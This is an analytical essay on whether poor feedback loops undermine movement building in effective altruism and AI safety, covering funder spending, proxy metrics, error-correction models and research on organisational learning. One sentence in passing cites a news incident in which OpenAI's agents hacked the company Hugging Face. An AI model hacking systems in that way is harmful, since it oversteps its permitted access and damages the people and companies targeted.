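# The feedback-loop argument against movement building, and the replies to it

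## What is movement building, and what would count as feedback on it?

Movement building tries to advance a cause by bringing people, attention or money to it, while object-level work addresses the problem itself. A student who starts a university club on the risks of AI is doing movement building, and so is a charity that persuades people to pledge part of their income. Doing research after joining the club, or buying malaria nets with the pledged money, is object-level work. The feedback-loop argument against movement building is that organisers judge it by recruits, engagement and pledges, so they seldom find out whether the cause is any better off.

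Most of the evidence comes from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and explicit reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and its members give to or work on global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. It includes policy work, security work and alignment research, a technical area in which researchers try to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend, and look for ways to tell whether a given system does.

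Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, keeps the two kinds of work in separate teams. Its job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, describes one team that funds work on the laws and norms governing AI, and another, for "capacity building", that funds ways to attract and support people. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines as one that could do severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale.) Capacity building here is close to what others call field-building, which is movement building aimed at a professional field. The capacity-building team used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name; longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. An older statement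 of purpose, in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, gives two aims, which are to increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophes, measurable by a headcount, and to help them reach their goals.

Movement building takes many forms, and most of them produce something easy to count. Kairos (2026), which brings people into AI safety, supports university groups, and its programme has grown from 15 student organisers a semester to over 100. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs free introductory courses that over 10,000 people have taken. *Lateral workshop applications* lists five services that give free career advice online, including 80,000 Hours and Successif, as well as conferences such as EAG New York. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Movement building also includes public campaigns. Astral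 Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

Movement building sometimes overlaps with object-level work. SPAR, a programme that Kairos runs, pairs newcomers with mentors on research projects, so it can produce findings as well as researchers.

### How much money is involved

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team says it gave away over $150 million in 2025 with a staff of 11, or about $14 million per staff member. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives newer totals for the funder, which combine field-building with technical safety research and security. Those totals are $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The 2026 total is on pace to exceed $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone.

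That doesn't mean field-building has tripled in a year, because some of the biggest new grants are for object-level research: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for the technical lab Redwood Research. But field-building organisations are also growing fast. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Its staff has grown from three in January 2026 to twelve, and it plans to reach eighteen by the end of the year. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within twelve months.

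Other funders are much smaller. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that relies on best guesses for many of its numbers, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million and those of the runner-up, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. The $351 million figure is a different count, drawn from public grant listings. So how one funder judges results matters a great deal to the whole field.

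Coefficient Giving describes its dollar figures as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding. A proxy is something people measure in place of the outcome they care about. Movement builders need many proxies because the outcome they care about comes after a long series of steps.

### From an advertisement to lower risk

The steps by which movement building should lead to object-level results are its chain of impact. Here is the chain for an introductory online course on AI safety, with rough times for each step.

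| Step | What the organiser can observe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Views, clicks, cost per click | Within hours |
| Application and enrolment | Applicants' backgrounds and plans, who takes up a place | Days to weeks |
| Completion | Attendance, readings ticked off, projects handed in | One week to about three months after the start |
| First job in the field | Replies to alumni surveys, public career profiles | Some months to several years |
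| Useful research | Papers, citations, other researchers' opinions, adoption by AI developers | Often a year or more into the job |
| Lower risk | Nothing directly | Perhaps never |

Arithmetic can estimate the results of the early steps. BlueDot Impact's *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on DEV* works through the numbers for a $1,000 campaign on DEV, a website for programmers. Of 100,000 views, 0.2% lead to a click, giving 200 clicks. Of those, 4% lead to the application form, giving 8 visits, and 15% of the visits end in an application. The expected result is therefore 1.2 applications, at a cost BlueDot rounds to $1,000 each.

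The same multiplication extends, in principle, to the end of the chain:

$$B = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k \times v$$

Here $B$ is the benefit, $N$ the number of people who see the advertisement, each $p$ the share who get through one more step, and $v$ the average reduction in risk per person who gets through them all. An organiser can count $N$ and estimate the first few shares within weeks, but nobody has measured $v$. Since the terms multiply, a broader advertisement that doubles applications but halves $v$ leaves $B$ unchanged, even though every number the organiser sees that month has improved. $v$ can also be negative, if the people who arrive do harm.

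Organisers need to build tools to measure even the middle of the chain. BlueDot Impact says that at the start of 2023 its staff didn't know whether students did the readings and had no reliable record of attendance. By the end of that year, students could tick off each reading on a new course website, and a custom video system recorded who came. Jobs are harder to track because graduates scatter and someone must decide which jobs count. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course, but gives no method alongside the figure.

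The last row of the table would hold ground truth, meaning evidence about whether the problem itself is getting better rather than about activity. A charity that hands out bednets can get some of this evidence by comparing malaria cases in districts with and without nets. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no cases to compare. A decade without one could mean that safety researchers did well, that everyone was lucky, or that the danger was small to begin with.

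### Delay, noise, validity and attribution

A feedback loop is a cycle in which someone observes the results of an action and changes the next action accordingly. An organiser could use any row of the table except the last in such a loop. How much the organiser learns from the loop depends on four properties of the feedback.

*Delay* is the time between the action and the observation. It matters most in relation to how often decisions are made. In early 2024 BlueDot Impact planned to launch a course every month. At that rate, by the time the organisers know who found a job within six months of finishing one course, they will have launched at least six more. Delays can shrink. Kairos used to estimate the "time-to-impact" of its most promising participants at one to three years and now estimates it at five to nine months. But what Kairos has observed is people moving into the work unusually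 fast, for instance by dropping out of university. The new estimate therefore implies a shorter wait for the observation in the fourth row of the table, but not for the one in the sixth.

*Noise* is the scatter that chance puts into a result. In comparing its LinkedIn advertisements of June 2024, BlueDot Impact kept only those with at least 10 clicks. Suppose two equally good advertisements, on equal budgets, draw 20 clicks between them. The count for either one has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 2.2$, and about one time in nine one advertisement will get at least twice as many clicks as the other by luck alone. With 2,000 clicks that practically never happens. (BlueDot did say that it would trust only significant differences.)

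Clicks are the easy case because organisers can buy more of them cheaply, but people are scarcer. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, tried to learn how BlueDot should prioritise paid marketing and got no good answer, partly because too few participants had come from the advertisements to analyse. Workshops have a similar problem. Suppose a workshop has about 30 participants, the size that Kairos runs, and a quarter of such people would go on to change careers. The expected number is 7.5 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so five and ten are both ordinary results, and an organiser who credits a new venue for the ten is probably mistaken. Results are even harder to interpret if a few people account for most of the value, as Kairos assumes. If one participant in fifty matters that much, more than half of all workshops of this size will have no such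 person, however well the organisers run them.

*Validity* is how closely a measure follows the outcome that matters. Feedback can be fast, plentiful and still invalid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser spends $1,000 on each of two advertisements for a course. The first has an alarming headline and costs $1 a click; of its 1,000 visitors, one is accepted onto the course. The second is a dry description of the syllabus aimed at security engineers. It costs $4 a click and brings 250 visitors, of whom five are accepted. By the next morning the organiser knows, with hardly any noise, that the first advertisement costs a quarter as much per click. But it costs five times as much per accepted applicant. Buying more clicks would reduce the noise but not the mismatch between clicks and good applicants.

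BlueDot Impact judged its advertisements by cost per click, which it called a "lossy proxy" for great people who will actually apply. It used clicks because they were relevant enough to the goal and numerous enough to compare. This gives up some validity to reduce noise, which is often sensible. For an August 2024 course on AI governance, paid marketing brought in about 15% of the accepted applicants, and BlueDot Impact reported the cost per accepted applicant, a measure closer to the goal. On Twitter that cost had fallen by about 11%, which BlueDot attributes to lessons from earlier campaigns. So a working feedback loop does exist at the advertising stage.

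Cost per accepted applicant is still a proxy. A proxy is a leading indicator when it is available early and people use it to predict a later outcome, and its validity depends on whether the prediction comes true. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, but Kairos notes that many more of them now seem to be of lower quality, and that strong applications have increased more slowly. Anyone who used total applications to predict growth in the number of future researchers would have overestimated it.

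*Attribution* is whether a result can be credited to the action. One version of the problem is the clerical task of identifying which advertisement brought in an applicant. BlueDot Impact discovered that LinkedIn did not track sign-ups by users in the European Economic Area, and concluded that nobody should trust the advertising platforms' own sign-up figures. It put tags in its links and asked applicants where they had heard of the course. Many answered "LinkedIn", which could mean a paid advertisement or a friend's post, so BlueDot Impact sent them a further survey to find out which.

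Better tags don't solve the other version, which is working out what would have happened without the programme (the counterfactual). Kairos reports that many SPAR applicants trace their interest in AI safety to events in the news, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the rise in applications would presumably have come whatever Kairos did. The same problem applies to jobs. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these outcomes, partly because many of the 80 had dealt with no other programme. That is some evidence that the credit doesn't belong to a rival programme, but much weaker evidence that these people would otherwise have stayed out of the field, since people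 can also find their way in alone. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a review of 17 programmes, every programme that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own reports of what they would have done.

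## What does the feedback-loop argument say?

The argument developed between August 2015 and December 2016, in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and in the comments under the later one. Supporters of movement building wrote both posts. They called movement building "meta" work because it happens one level above the work on a cause.

### From long chains to poor feedback

Wildeford (2015, writing as Peter Hurford), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, described a plan that he admitted sounded a bit silly, though he had funded a form of it himself. A donor pays the salary of someone who finds volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new effective altruism groups at universities, the groups recruit students, and the students graduate, earn money and give it to effective charities. Wildeford counted five steps between the plan and its effect, and any of them could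 fail. For instance, the groups might never start, or might recruit too few donors. If each step had an 80% chance of working, to use an invented figure, all five would work about a third of the time.

This was a point about risk. A plan that fails two times in three can still be the best use of the money if it achieves enough when it succeeds. Wildeford himself was aiming to give half of his donations to movement building. He advised scrutinising a plan more the further it is from its effect, but he didn't discuss how the donor would find out that a step had failed.

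*Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (Shah 2016) came closer to that question. Rohin Shah, who led the effective altruism group at Berkeley and helped to coordinate others, pointed out that each organisation in a chain of impact judges itself by some number, so in practice people work with a "chain of metrics". In his example, a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism that supported local groups might count how many groups had grown large. The groups might count pledges to Giving What We Can, which counted both pledges and the money pledged. The charities that received the money had their own measures, such as the cost of each bednet.

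Shah then imagined how each organisation could improve its number without doing much good. A local group could hold a big speaker event and count every vaguely interested student as a member. It could offer free food, press people to sign the pledge, and lose most of them soon after. Giving What We Can could build its community around members who already had salaries, because they would donate soonest, while the students lost interest. A bednet charity could cut its cost per net by working where distribution is cheap rather than where malaria is worst. Overestimates would also multiply along the chain. If four organisations in a row each overstated their effect by 50%, the combined estimate would be about five times the true figure.

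Shah didn't think all this was happening. He could believe a weaker version, in which pledges from local groups were worse than the average pledge, and he thought groups sometimes sacrificed the quality of pledges for quantity. He also thought a bednet charity, at one end of the chain, would still do a lot of good with a badly chosen metric. But if every metric in the chain had gone wrong, it would be doubtful that the team supporting local groups, at the other end, was having much effect.

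In the comments, someone whom Wildeford identifies only as Howie suggested that a community may learn more if it does more object-level work, partly because such work "might have better feedback loops". This was one of several mechanisms Howie thought plausible; another was that people who work on a cause become experts in it. Howie left open whether a community learns faster by teaching its current members or by recruiting people who already have the knowledge. That matters because recruiting, for example, an experienced biologist is also movement building.

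Another commenter went further the next day, arguing that opportunities for easy, informal movement building, such as persuading an aunt to give to a better charity, soon run out. The remaining work is worth less, and its results are slower and more ambiguous, so people can easily miss the point at which they should have stopped. The commenter thought full-time movement building was the most difficult work of all "because of poor feedback loops", and the easiest to do harm with, since it could damage the reputation of effective altruism or of charity as a whole.

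### The premises

None of these writers set out the argument step by step, so here is one way to do it, with the main reply to each premise.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Movement builders judge success by proxies, such as recruits, engagement and pledges. | Empirical | Some organisations also do research, so they have other ways to judge their work. |
| 2. Those proxies follow the outcome that matters only weakly. | Empirical | Organisers can validate early indicators against later outcomes. |
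| 3. Evidence about the outcome itself arrives too late to guide decisions, or never arrives. | Empirical | Surveys years later can fill the gap. |
| 4. So movement builders leave many of their errors uncorrected. | Inference from 1, 2 and 3 | Organisers know the risks and can find errors in other ways. |
| 5. Uncorrected errors persist and accumulate. | Partly true by definition, partly empirical | Errors can cancel out, or stop mattering when circumstances change. |
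| 6. Object-level work gets better feedback. | Empirical | Much alignment research lacks good feedback too. |

The conclusion is that object-level work deserves more people and money than a comparison of estimated results would suggest.

The argument that errors go uncorrected depends on the proxies being weak and the outcome arriving late. If sign-ups predicted the outcome well, organisers could use them to correct errors even though the outcome took ten years. If the outcome arrived within a month, they wouldn't need sign-ups. A critic therefore has to refute only one of these premises. In practice, both replies depend on the same evidence, because validating an early indicator requires finding out what later happened to at least some participants.

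The inference also overlooks that organisers can notice mistakes by looking at individual cases. Shah praised 80,000 Hours for publishing accounts of people who had changed their career plans. A reader can judge from such an account whether the new career looks useful, whatever the totals are. This feedback is limited, since an organisation will naturally publish its successes.

An error that nobody corrects will persist unless circumstances change, more or less by definition. Whether errors accumulate or grow is a separate empirical question.

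Poor feedback in movement building is a reason to switch to object-level work only if the feedback there is better. The comparison also depends on which work is on each side. Looking back in 2021, Shah wrote that he would drop the label "meta" and talk about properties of the work, such as having a long chain of impact. Some object-level work also has a long chain, so it is vulnerable to the same argument. For example, a policy researcher's report might influence an official, who might influence a law, which might make an AI company more careful.

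### How correlations shrink along a chain

The claim about weak proxies can hold even when every neighbouring pair of measures looks well connected. Suppose that the organisers of a workshop series record four things for each workshop: sign-ups, the participants' enthusiasm at the end, how many of them take jobs in the field, and the value of the research they go on to do. Suppose also that sign-ups correlate with enthusiasm at 0.6, enthusiasm with jobs at 0.5, and jobs with research at 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) If the relationships are linear and each measure depends only on the one before it, the correlation between sign-ups and research is the product:

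$$r = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

The numbers multiply because each correlation applies to the result of the previous step. If a workshop's sign-ups are one standard deviation above average, then on average its enthusiasm will be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the number of jobs 0.5 times that, or 0.3, and the value of the research 0.4 times that, or 0.12. Squaring this overall correlation of 0.12 gives the share of the variation in research value that sign-ups explain, about 1.4%.

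Suppose the organisers compare two workshops and repeat the format that drew more sign-ups. If the measures follow normal distributions, that format will also have led to the more valuable research about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even if the organisers wait and count jobs instead, they will choose correctly only about 63% of the time. They would also struggle to learn from their own records whether sign-ups predict research at all, because they would need about 540 workshops, or 45 years of monthly ones, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

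The example assumes that each measure depends only on the one before it. Without that assumption, correlations of 0.6 between sign-ups and enthusiasm and 0.5 between enthusiasm and jobs are compatible with any correlation from −0.39 to 0.99 between sign-ups and jobs. The correlation would be higher than the product of the two if, say, a well-known host organisation attracted applicants and its name also helped them get hired. It would be lower, and perhaps negative, if organisers raised sign-ups by offering, say, free food, which attracted less committed people. So organisers can't work out how good their first measure is by checking each link separately. They have to record both sign-ups and jobs for the same workshops.

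### Todd's reply, and Shah's own view

Soon after Wildeford's post appeared, people began to cite it as a reason not to fund movement building. Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, replied that this was the wrong conclusion. Ben Todd worked at 80,000 Hours, one of the organisations in question. He wrote that most people working at such charities already knew the arguments, and that everyone agreed a movement shouldn't consist entirely of promoting itself, but that the current balance was what mattered. He estimated that effective altruism spent less than 5% of its resources on meta work and guessed that 10–20% would be about right. Unlike Wildeford, he counted research into which causes and charities are best as meta work. He added that many of these charities had decent evidence that each dollar they spent had moved more than ten dollars to other charities.

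Knowing that a proxy is weak doesn't give organisers a better one, so their awareness is only partly reassuring. BlueDot Impact, for instance, kept using clicks although it knew their weakness. Awareness helps when it leads someone to collect better evidence or discount an estimate.

The point about leverage is stronger. If a dollar spent on movement building moves ten dollars, errors could waste almost nine tenths of the benefit before giving the dollar directly would do more good. The feedback-loop argument, as its proponents stated it, doesn't estimate how much benefit the errors waste, so it can't by itself outweigh the multiplier. But the multiplier comes from the same kind of evidence that the argument questions. Shah noted that Giving What We Can, for example, relied on pledgers' own reports of what they would have donated otherwise.

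Todd returned to the subject in the comments on Shah's post, asking for a detailed case that these problems were real and not just possible. Shah offered some speculative examples but said that an outsider could hardly prove any of them. He couldn't tell, for example, whether Giving What We Can was improving its metrics at the expense of the good it did, "since all I can see are its metrics". In 2021 he called the lack of demonstrated cases the biggest criticism of his post. Anyone who makes the feedback-loop argument faces the same difficulty, because if the argument is correct, nobody has collected most of the data that would prove it. This explains why proof is scarce, but the scarcity isn't evidence for the argument.

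Shah didn't want movement building to shrink. He thought most of these charities were doing great work and should get more money, but he worried that impressive leverage ratios might attract too much funding in the future. He also doubted that it was worth creating a separate evaluator for such charities, or doing much research on their counterfactual effects, partly because so little money went to them. That reason no longer applies. Todd estimated that effective altruism spent a couple of million dollars on meta work in 2014, a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away in 2025.

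### "Shorter feedback loops"

Bergal (2026), a member of that team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that movement building is still underrated. She thinks that many of the people AI safety organisations are now hiring for technical and policy work could do more good by founding capacity-building organisations or joining them early. To support this, she collected remarks from people who work on other things. Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote that capacity building "often has more social contact and shorter feedback loops than other types of work". This seems to directly contradict the claim Howie made almost ten years earlier.

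Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, gave Bergal a more direct challenge to the argument, using the example of MATS, a programme in which new AI safety researchers work with mentors. He thinks MATS has helped produce a huge amount of research that he is glad exists, and that any rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working there early on has turned out badly. His view is useful evidence because he does object-level work himself and is judging the research rather than the number of participants. But it concerns one prominent programme, and he gave it years after the decisions it might have informed.

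Levin and Howie can both be right, because they were probably talking about different kinds of feedback. Levin mentioned short feedback loops, along with social contact, as reasons the work can be rewarding. Someone who runs a weekend retreat knows by Sunday evening whether the conversations went well, and may know within weeks who has applied for a fellowship. Howie was asking how a community learns which work does the most good, which is more a question of whether the feedback is valid than of how soon it arrives. An organiser can get plenty of the feedback Levin described and almost none of the kind Howie meant.

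80,000 Hours provided an example of the difference. Shah had quoted an average cost of £1,667 for each significant change of career plan it brought about. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that the 2016 figure was more like £300, because the career guide and workshop kept improving, staff had become better at promoting them, and the fixed costs were now spread over about a million readers a year. The organisation was getting better at something it could measure, but the fall in cost doesn't show whether the average new plan was good, or whether it had become better or worse since the cheaper methods came in.

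Fast feedback on a weak proxy can still be worth having. Suppose the workshop organisers learn enough from each workshop to raise sign-ups by one standard deviation at the next. If the correlation of 0.12 is causal and continues to hold, each round raises the expected value of the research by 0.12 standard deviations, and five rounds raise it by 0.6. A research group that got feedback only once in the same period, and improved its own measure by one standard deviation, would gain as much only if that measure had a correlation of 0.6 with the value of the research, five times as strong.

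But the correlation may not hold once the organisers try to raise sign-ups. It may well hold if they describe the workshop more clearly to suitable people. If they instead use free food and social pressure, sign-ups will rise without the research improving, and frequent feedback will only lead them further in the wrong direction.

Validity also depends on which outcome people care about, and movement builders in AI safety don't all agree on that. Under Bergal's post, one commenter worried that half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replied that very little of the impact of people in the field comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk. If that is right, an organiser who carefully validated sign-ups against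 published papers would still be measuring the wrong outcome.

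## Do uncorrected errors persist, or do they also grow?

Suppose the organisers of a workshop series on AI safety believe that applicants need two years of programming experience to benefit, when they need five. If the organisers never find out, they will go on admitting people with too little experience. But the error will grow only if they make new mistakes on top of it, or if it spreads to more people and more money.

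### A model of correction

A simple equation separates persistence from growth. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from real programmes:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + u_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error in the organisers' belief at cycle $t$ (three years of experience, in the example), $k$ is the share of that error they correct each cycle, and $u_t$ is a fresh error that averages zero and has variance $s^2$. A fresh error might arise when a new staff member generalises from one memorable participant, or when the organisers don't notice a change in the skills the field needs.

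If nothing corrects the organisers' three-year error and no new errors arise, they stay wrong by three years. If each cycle also adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the variance rises by $s^2$ per cycle and reaches $t s^2$ after $t$ cycles. After sixteen quarterly workshops, or four years, the standard deviation is $4s$. If $s$ is six months, organisers who began with exactly the right belief will typically be about two years out. They would be eight years out if every new error were six months in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel.

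Even weak correction stops this growth. Once the variance $V$ has settled, it satisfies $V = (1-k)^2 V + s^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{s^2}{k(2-k)}$$

If the organisers correct half of their error each cycle, its standard deviation settles at about $1.15s$, or seven months. If they correct only a tenth, it settles at $2.3s$. Errors of this kind therefore grow without limit only if the organisers learn nothing about the belief.

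But the feedback also has to be unbiased. Suppose the organisers judge each workshop by the ratings on its last day, and beginners give higher ratings because everything is new to them. If the ratings point to a belief that is wrong by $b$, the organisers' error will settle around $b$, and correcting more strongly only gets them there sooner. (Doctors have the same problem when a drug improves a laboratory reading without helping the patient.) This error persists but doesn't keep growing. Even so, it can be larger for a long time than the error they would have had without feedback. If the organisers start out right, $b$ is $3s$ and they correct half of the apparent error each time, they would do better without the ratings for the first ten cycles.

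Late feedback causes a different problem. If news about participants arrives $L$ cycles late, the organisers are correcting the error they had $L$ cycles ago:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-L} + u_t$$

Correction then works only if $k$ is below

$$2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2L+1)}\right)$$

which is about 0.45 when $L$ is 3. Above the limit, the organisers overreact. Take a long-standing error of 1, a delay of three cycles and $k = 0.5$, with no fresh errors. After two cycles the error is gone, but the news still concerns the old error, so the organisers keep correcting. By the fifth cycle they are wrong by 1.25 in the opposite direction, and by the twelfth they are wrong by 1.5 in the original one.

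*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proved this limit for training neural networks across many processors, where each update may rely on calculations from an out-of-date version of the network. The formula gives a limit of about 0.15 for a delay of ten updates. In the paper's simulation, a step size of 0.2 made the process diverge quickly at that delay.

The remedy is to make smaller corrections. For a monthly course whose organisers learn about jobs six months later, $k$ has to stay below about 0.24. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites a stricter condition, under which the error shrinks without swinging past zero. With a delay of three cycles, this condition requires $k$ to be at most about 0.105.

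The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) in each of these cases, as a multiple of $s$, for organisers who start with no error.

| How the organisers correct | After 16 cycles | After 32 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Half of the error each cycle | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Half, using a measure biased by $3s$ | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A fifth, three cycles late | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Half, three cycles late | 3.8 | 6.6 |

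So slow feedback is useful if organisers don't overreact to it. This weakens the part of the feedback-loop argument that relies on delay, at least for outcomes that arrive eventually. The part that relies on weak proxies is harder to answer, because a biased measure leaves a lasting error however patient the organisers are.

### How people learn from poor feedback

The model assumes that organisers respond sensibly to whatever they observe, and some organisations do learn very well. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations learn from experience, describes studies of aircraft factories from the 1930s and 1940s. The labour cost of the $n$th airframe was roughly $C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$, where $a$ is a positive constant, so costs kept falling as a factory built more. But factory managers can count the hours that go into an airframe and tell whether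 it is finished.

Levitt and March also describe what they call superstitious learning, in which "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people have misunderstood which actions led to which outcomes. It tends to happen when results hardly depend on what the organisation does. In very good times almost any routine seems to work, so the organisation becomes committed to whatever it tried early on. In very bad times nothing works, so it keeps changing its routines without finding a better one. Recruiting for AI safety in 2026 looks like a case of very good times. Many applicants to SPAR came because of events in the news, so a similar programme could have rewritten its advertisements, well or badly, and seen applications rise either way.

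Organisations can also change too often. Levitt and March warn that frequent small changes tend to produce random drift, because people alter the situation before they have understood it. Something similar happens in the model if the measure is noisy. Suppose each reading is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $3s$. Organisers who fully adopt every new reading end up with a typical error of $3.2s$, while those who move a quarter of the way towards each one end up with $1.9s$.

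Levitt and March also describe an error that does grow by itself, the competency trap. An organisation practises an inferior method, gets better at it, and so has even more reason to prefer it to a superior method it has hardly tried. A team that has spent five years improving its online course might try one-to-one mentoring once, awkwardly. The course would get better results, and the team would spend another year improving it. Levitt and March add that the trap is less likely to hold when the other method is much better, since even a clumsy trial may then show its advantage.

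Company mergers provide a more direct test of superstitious learning, since managers make them rarely and find the results hard to judge. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examined mergers between American banks. When managers thought their previous acquisitions had been more successful, their next one tended to perform worse. The pattern was stronger among managers with more experience, and weaker where their experience was more varied or where the bank had systematically written down its lessons. This suggests that repeating a decision can increase confidence faster than skill. The finding is a correlation, though, and banks, unlike workshop series, have accounts in which a poor merger may eventually show up.

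People who select other people also have the problem that their own decisions determine what they see. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situations in which they will use it, and wicked if the two are systematically mismatched. Their opening example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he was always right because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next.

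They illustrate the idea with a manager who hires people on the basis of a test. The manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. Those who get the job may also receive help, such as excellent mentors, that improves their performance and makes the test look better than it is. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing. The same problems could affect an AI safety fellowship, whose staff see results only for the people they accepted, and give those people mentors and introductions to employers. If 12 of 30 fellows find jobs in the field, the staff may conclude that they choose well, but they could have got the same result by choosing fellows at random and then helping them a great deal. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes the same difficulty, since selected athletes get the coaching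 and funding they need to succeed, and their success then seems to confirm the selectors' judgment.

Collecting more data of the same type may not help. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a larger sample reduces random mismatches, but systematic ones can remain. A fellowship that has accepted 3,000 people still knows nothing about the people it turned down unless it asks them. However, the framework only classifies environments as kind or wicked, and doesn't measure how wicked any of them is. An organiser could make the environment kinder by following up with some rejected applicants.

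An error can also end when the bias stops. In the laboratory study *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, misleading feedback made people worse at fine visual judgements. Their performance recovered once the biased feedback ended, partly because they had been monitoring the task for themselves. This fits the model, in which an error caused by a biased measure lasts only as long as people use the measure. However, these people could still see what they were judging, whereas an organiser who stops trusting enthusiasm ratings can't observe the reduction in risk instead.

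The organisers' own sense that they are learning isn't a reliable check either. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement fails, and Gary Klein had spent his studying cases where it works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust only when the environment offers valid cues and the experts have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions, and could detect dangerous infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. The article lists personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the experienced professionals who performed poorly, and choosing people for a fellowship seems closer to their work than to the nurses'.

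Kahneman had once been a selector himself, assessing candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt he came to know each candidate and could foresee how they would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed him that his assessments had almost no validity, but his intuitive confidence in judging the next candidate was as strong as before. In the model, this would be a $k$ close to zero, and better data alone wouldn't raise it. A formal rule might, for example if the staff committed in advance to dropping an interview that failed to predict anything.

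Kahneman and Klein also argue that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. This would naturally be true of movement builders, who get far better feedback on running a workshop than on choosing its participants. They may feel equally expert at both.

### How movement building could multiply an error

So far the error has been confined to one team. Movement building is unusual because it also produces more movement builders. For example, a student joins a university group, learns how to explain AI risk and whom to invite, and runs the group two years later. Levitt and March observe that an organisation's routines preserve the lessons of experience without the experience itself. A new organiser may learn from a handbook that a free dinner brings in good members, without learning that the advice came from one lucky term in 2019.

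The number of people acting on an error can therefore grow while the error stays the same size. If the total damage is roughly the average error multiplied by the number of organisers, the average error has to halve each time the number of organisers doubles to keep the damage constant. Kairos's university programme now supports roughly seven times as many student organisers as it once did, so any mistake in its training would have had to shrink by about 85% for the total damage not to grow.

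As a movement grows, people copy its good advice as well as its errors. If a movement doubles in size and wastes a quarter of its effort both before and after, its waste and its useful work have both doubled, which is a weak argument against movement building. The feedback-loop argument works only if errors grow faster than the good being done, and copying alone doesn't cause that.

Selection could make uncorrected errors grow. The Effective Altruism Forum post *bad omens in current community building* describes a friend, a student who joined an introductory fellowship where the organisers invited criticism of the basic arguments. When he offered some, they thanked him, gave no reply that satisfied him, and went on to build on the claims he had questioned. If people like him leave and the people who found the arguments convincing become the next organisers, each generation will contain fewer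 people who would notice a mistake. One story can't show how often this happens, and some critics presumably leave because they are wrong.

Shared training also makes errors harder to detect. If 100 groups made independent mistakes, each with a standard deviation of $s$, the average mistake would have a standard deviation of only $s/10$, and anyone comparing the groups could learn from the differences. If all 100 inherit the same mistake from one handbook, it doesn't average out, and comparing the groups won't reveal it. The nurses' story shows a good way to avoid this. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using and confirmed them with nurses at a different hospital before turning them into a course for newcomers.

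Funders could also multiply errors by expanding whatever scores well. Suppose a funder gives two programmes the same starting budget. Programme A does 1 unit of good per dollar but scores 1.5, perhaps because it is good at collecting enthusiastic testimonials. Programme B does 1.5 units and scores 1. Each round, the funder multiplies each programme's budget by its score. After four rounds A has 84% of the money, and the good done per dollar has fallen from 1.25 units to 1.08. The scores are as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but more of the money is in the programme they overrate.

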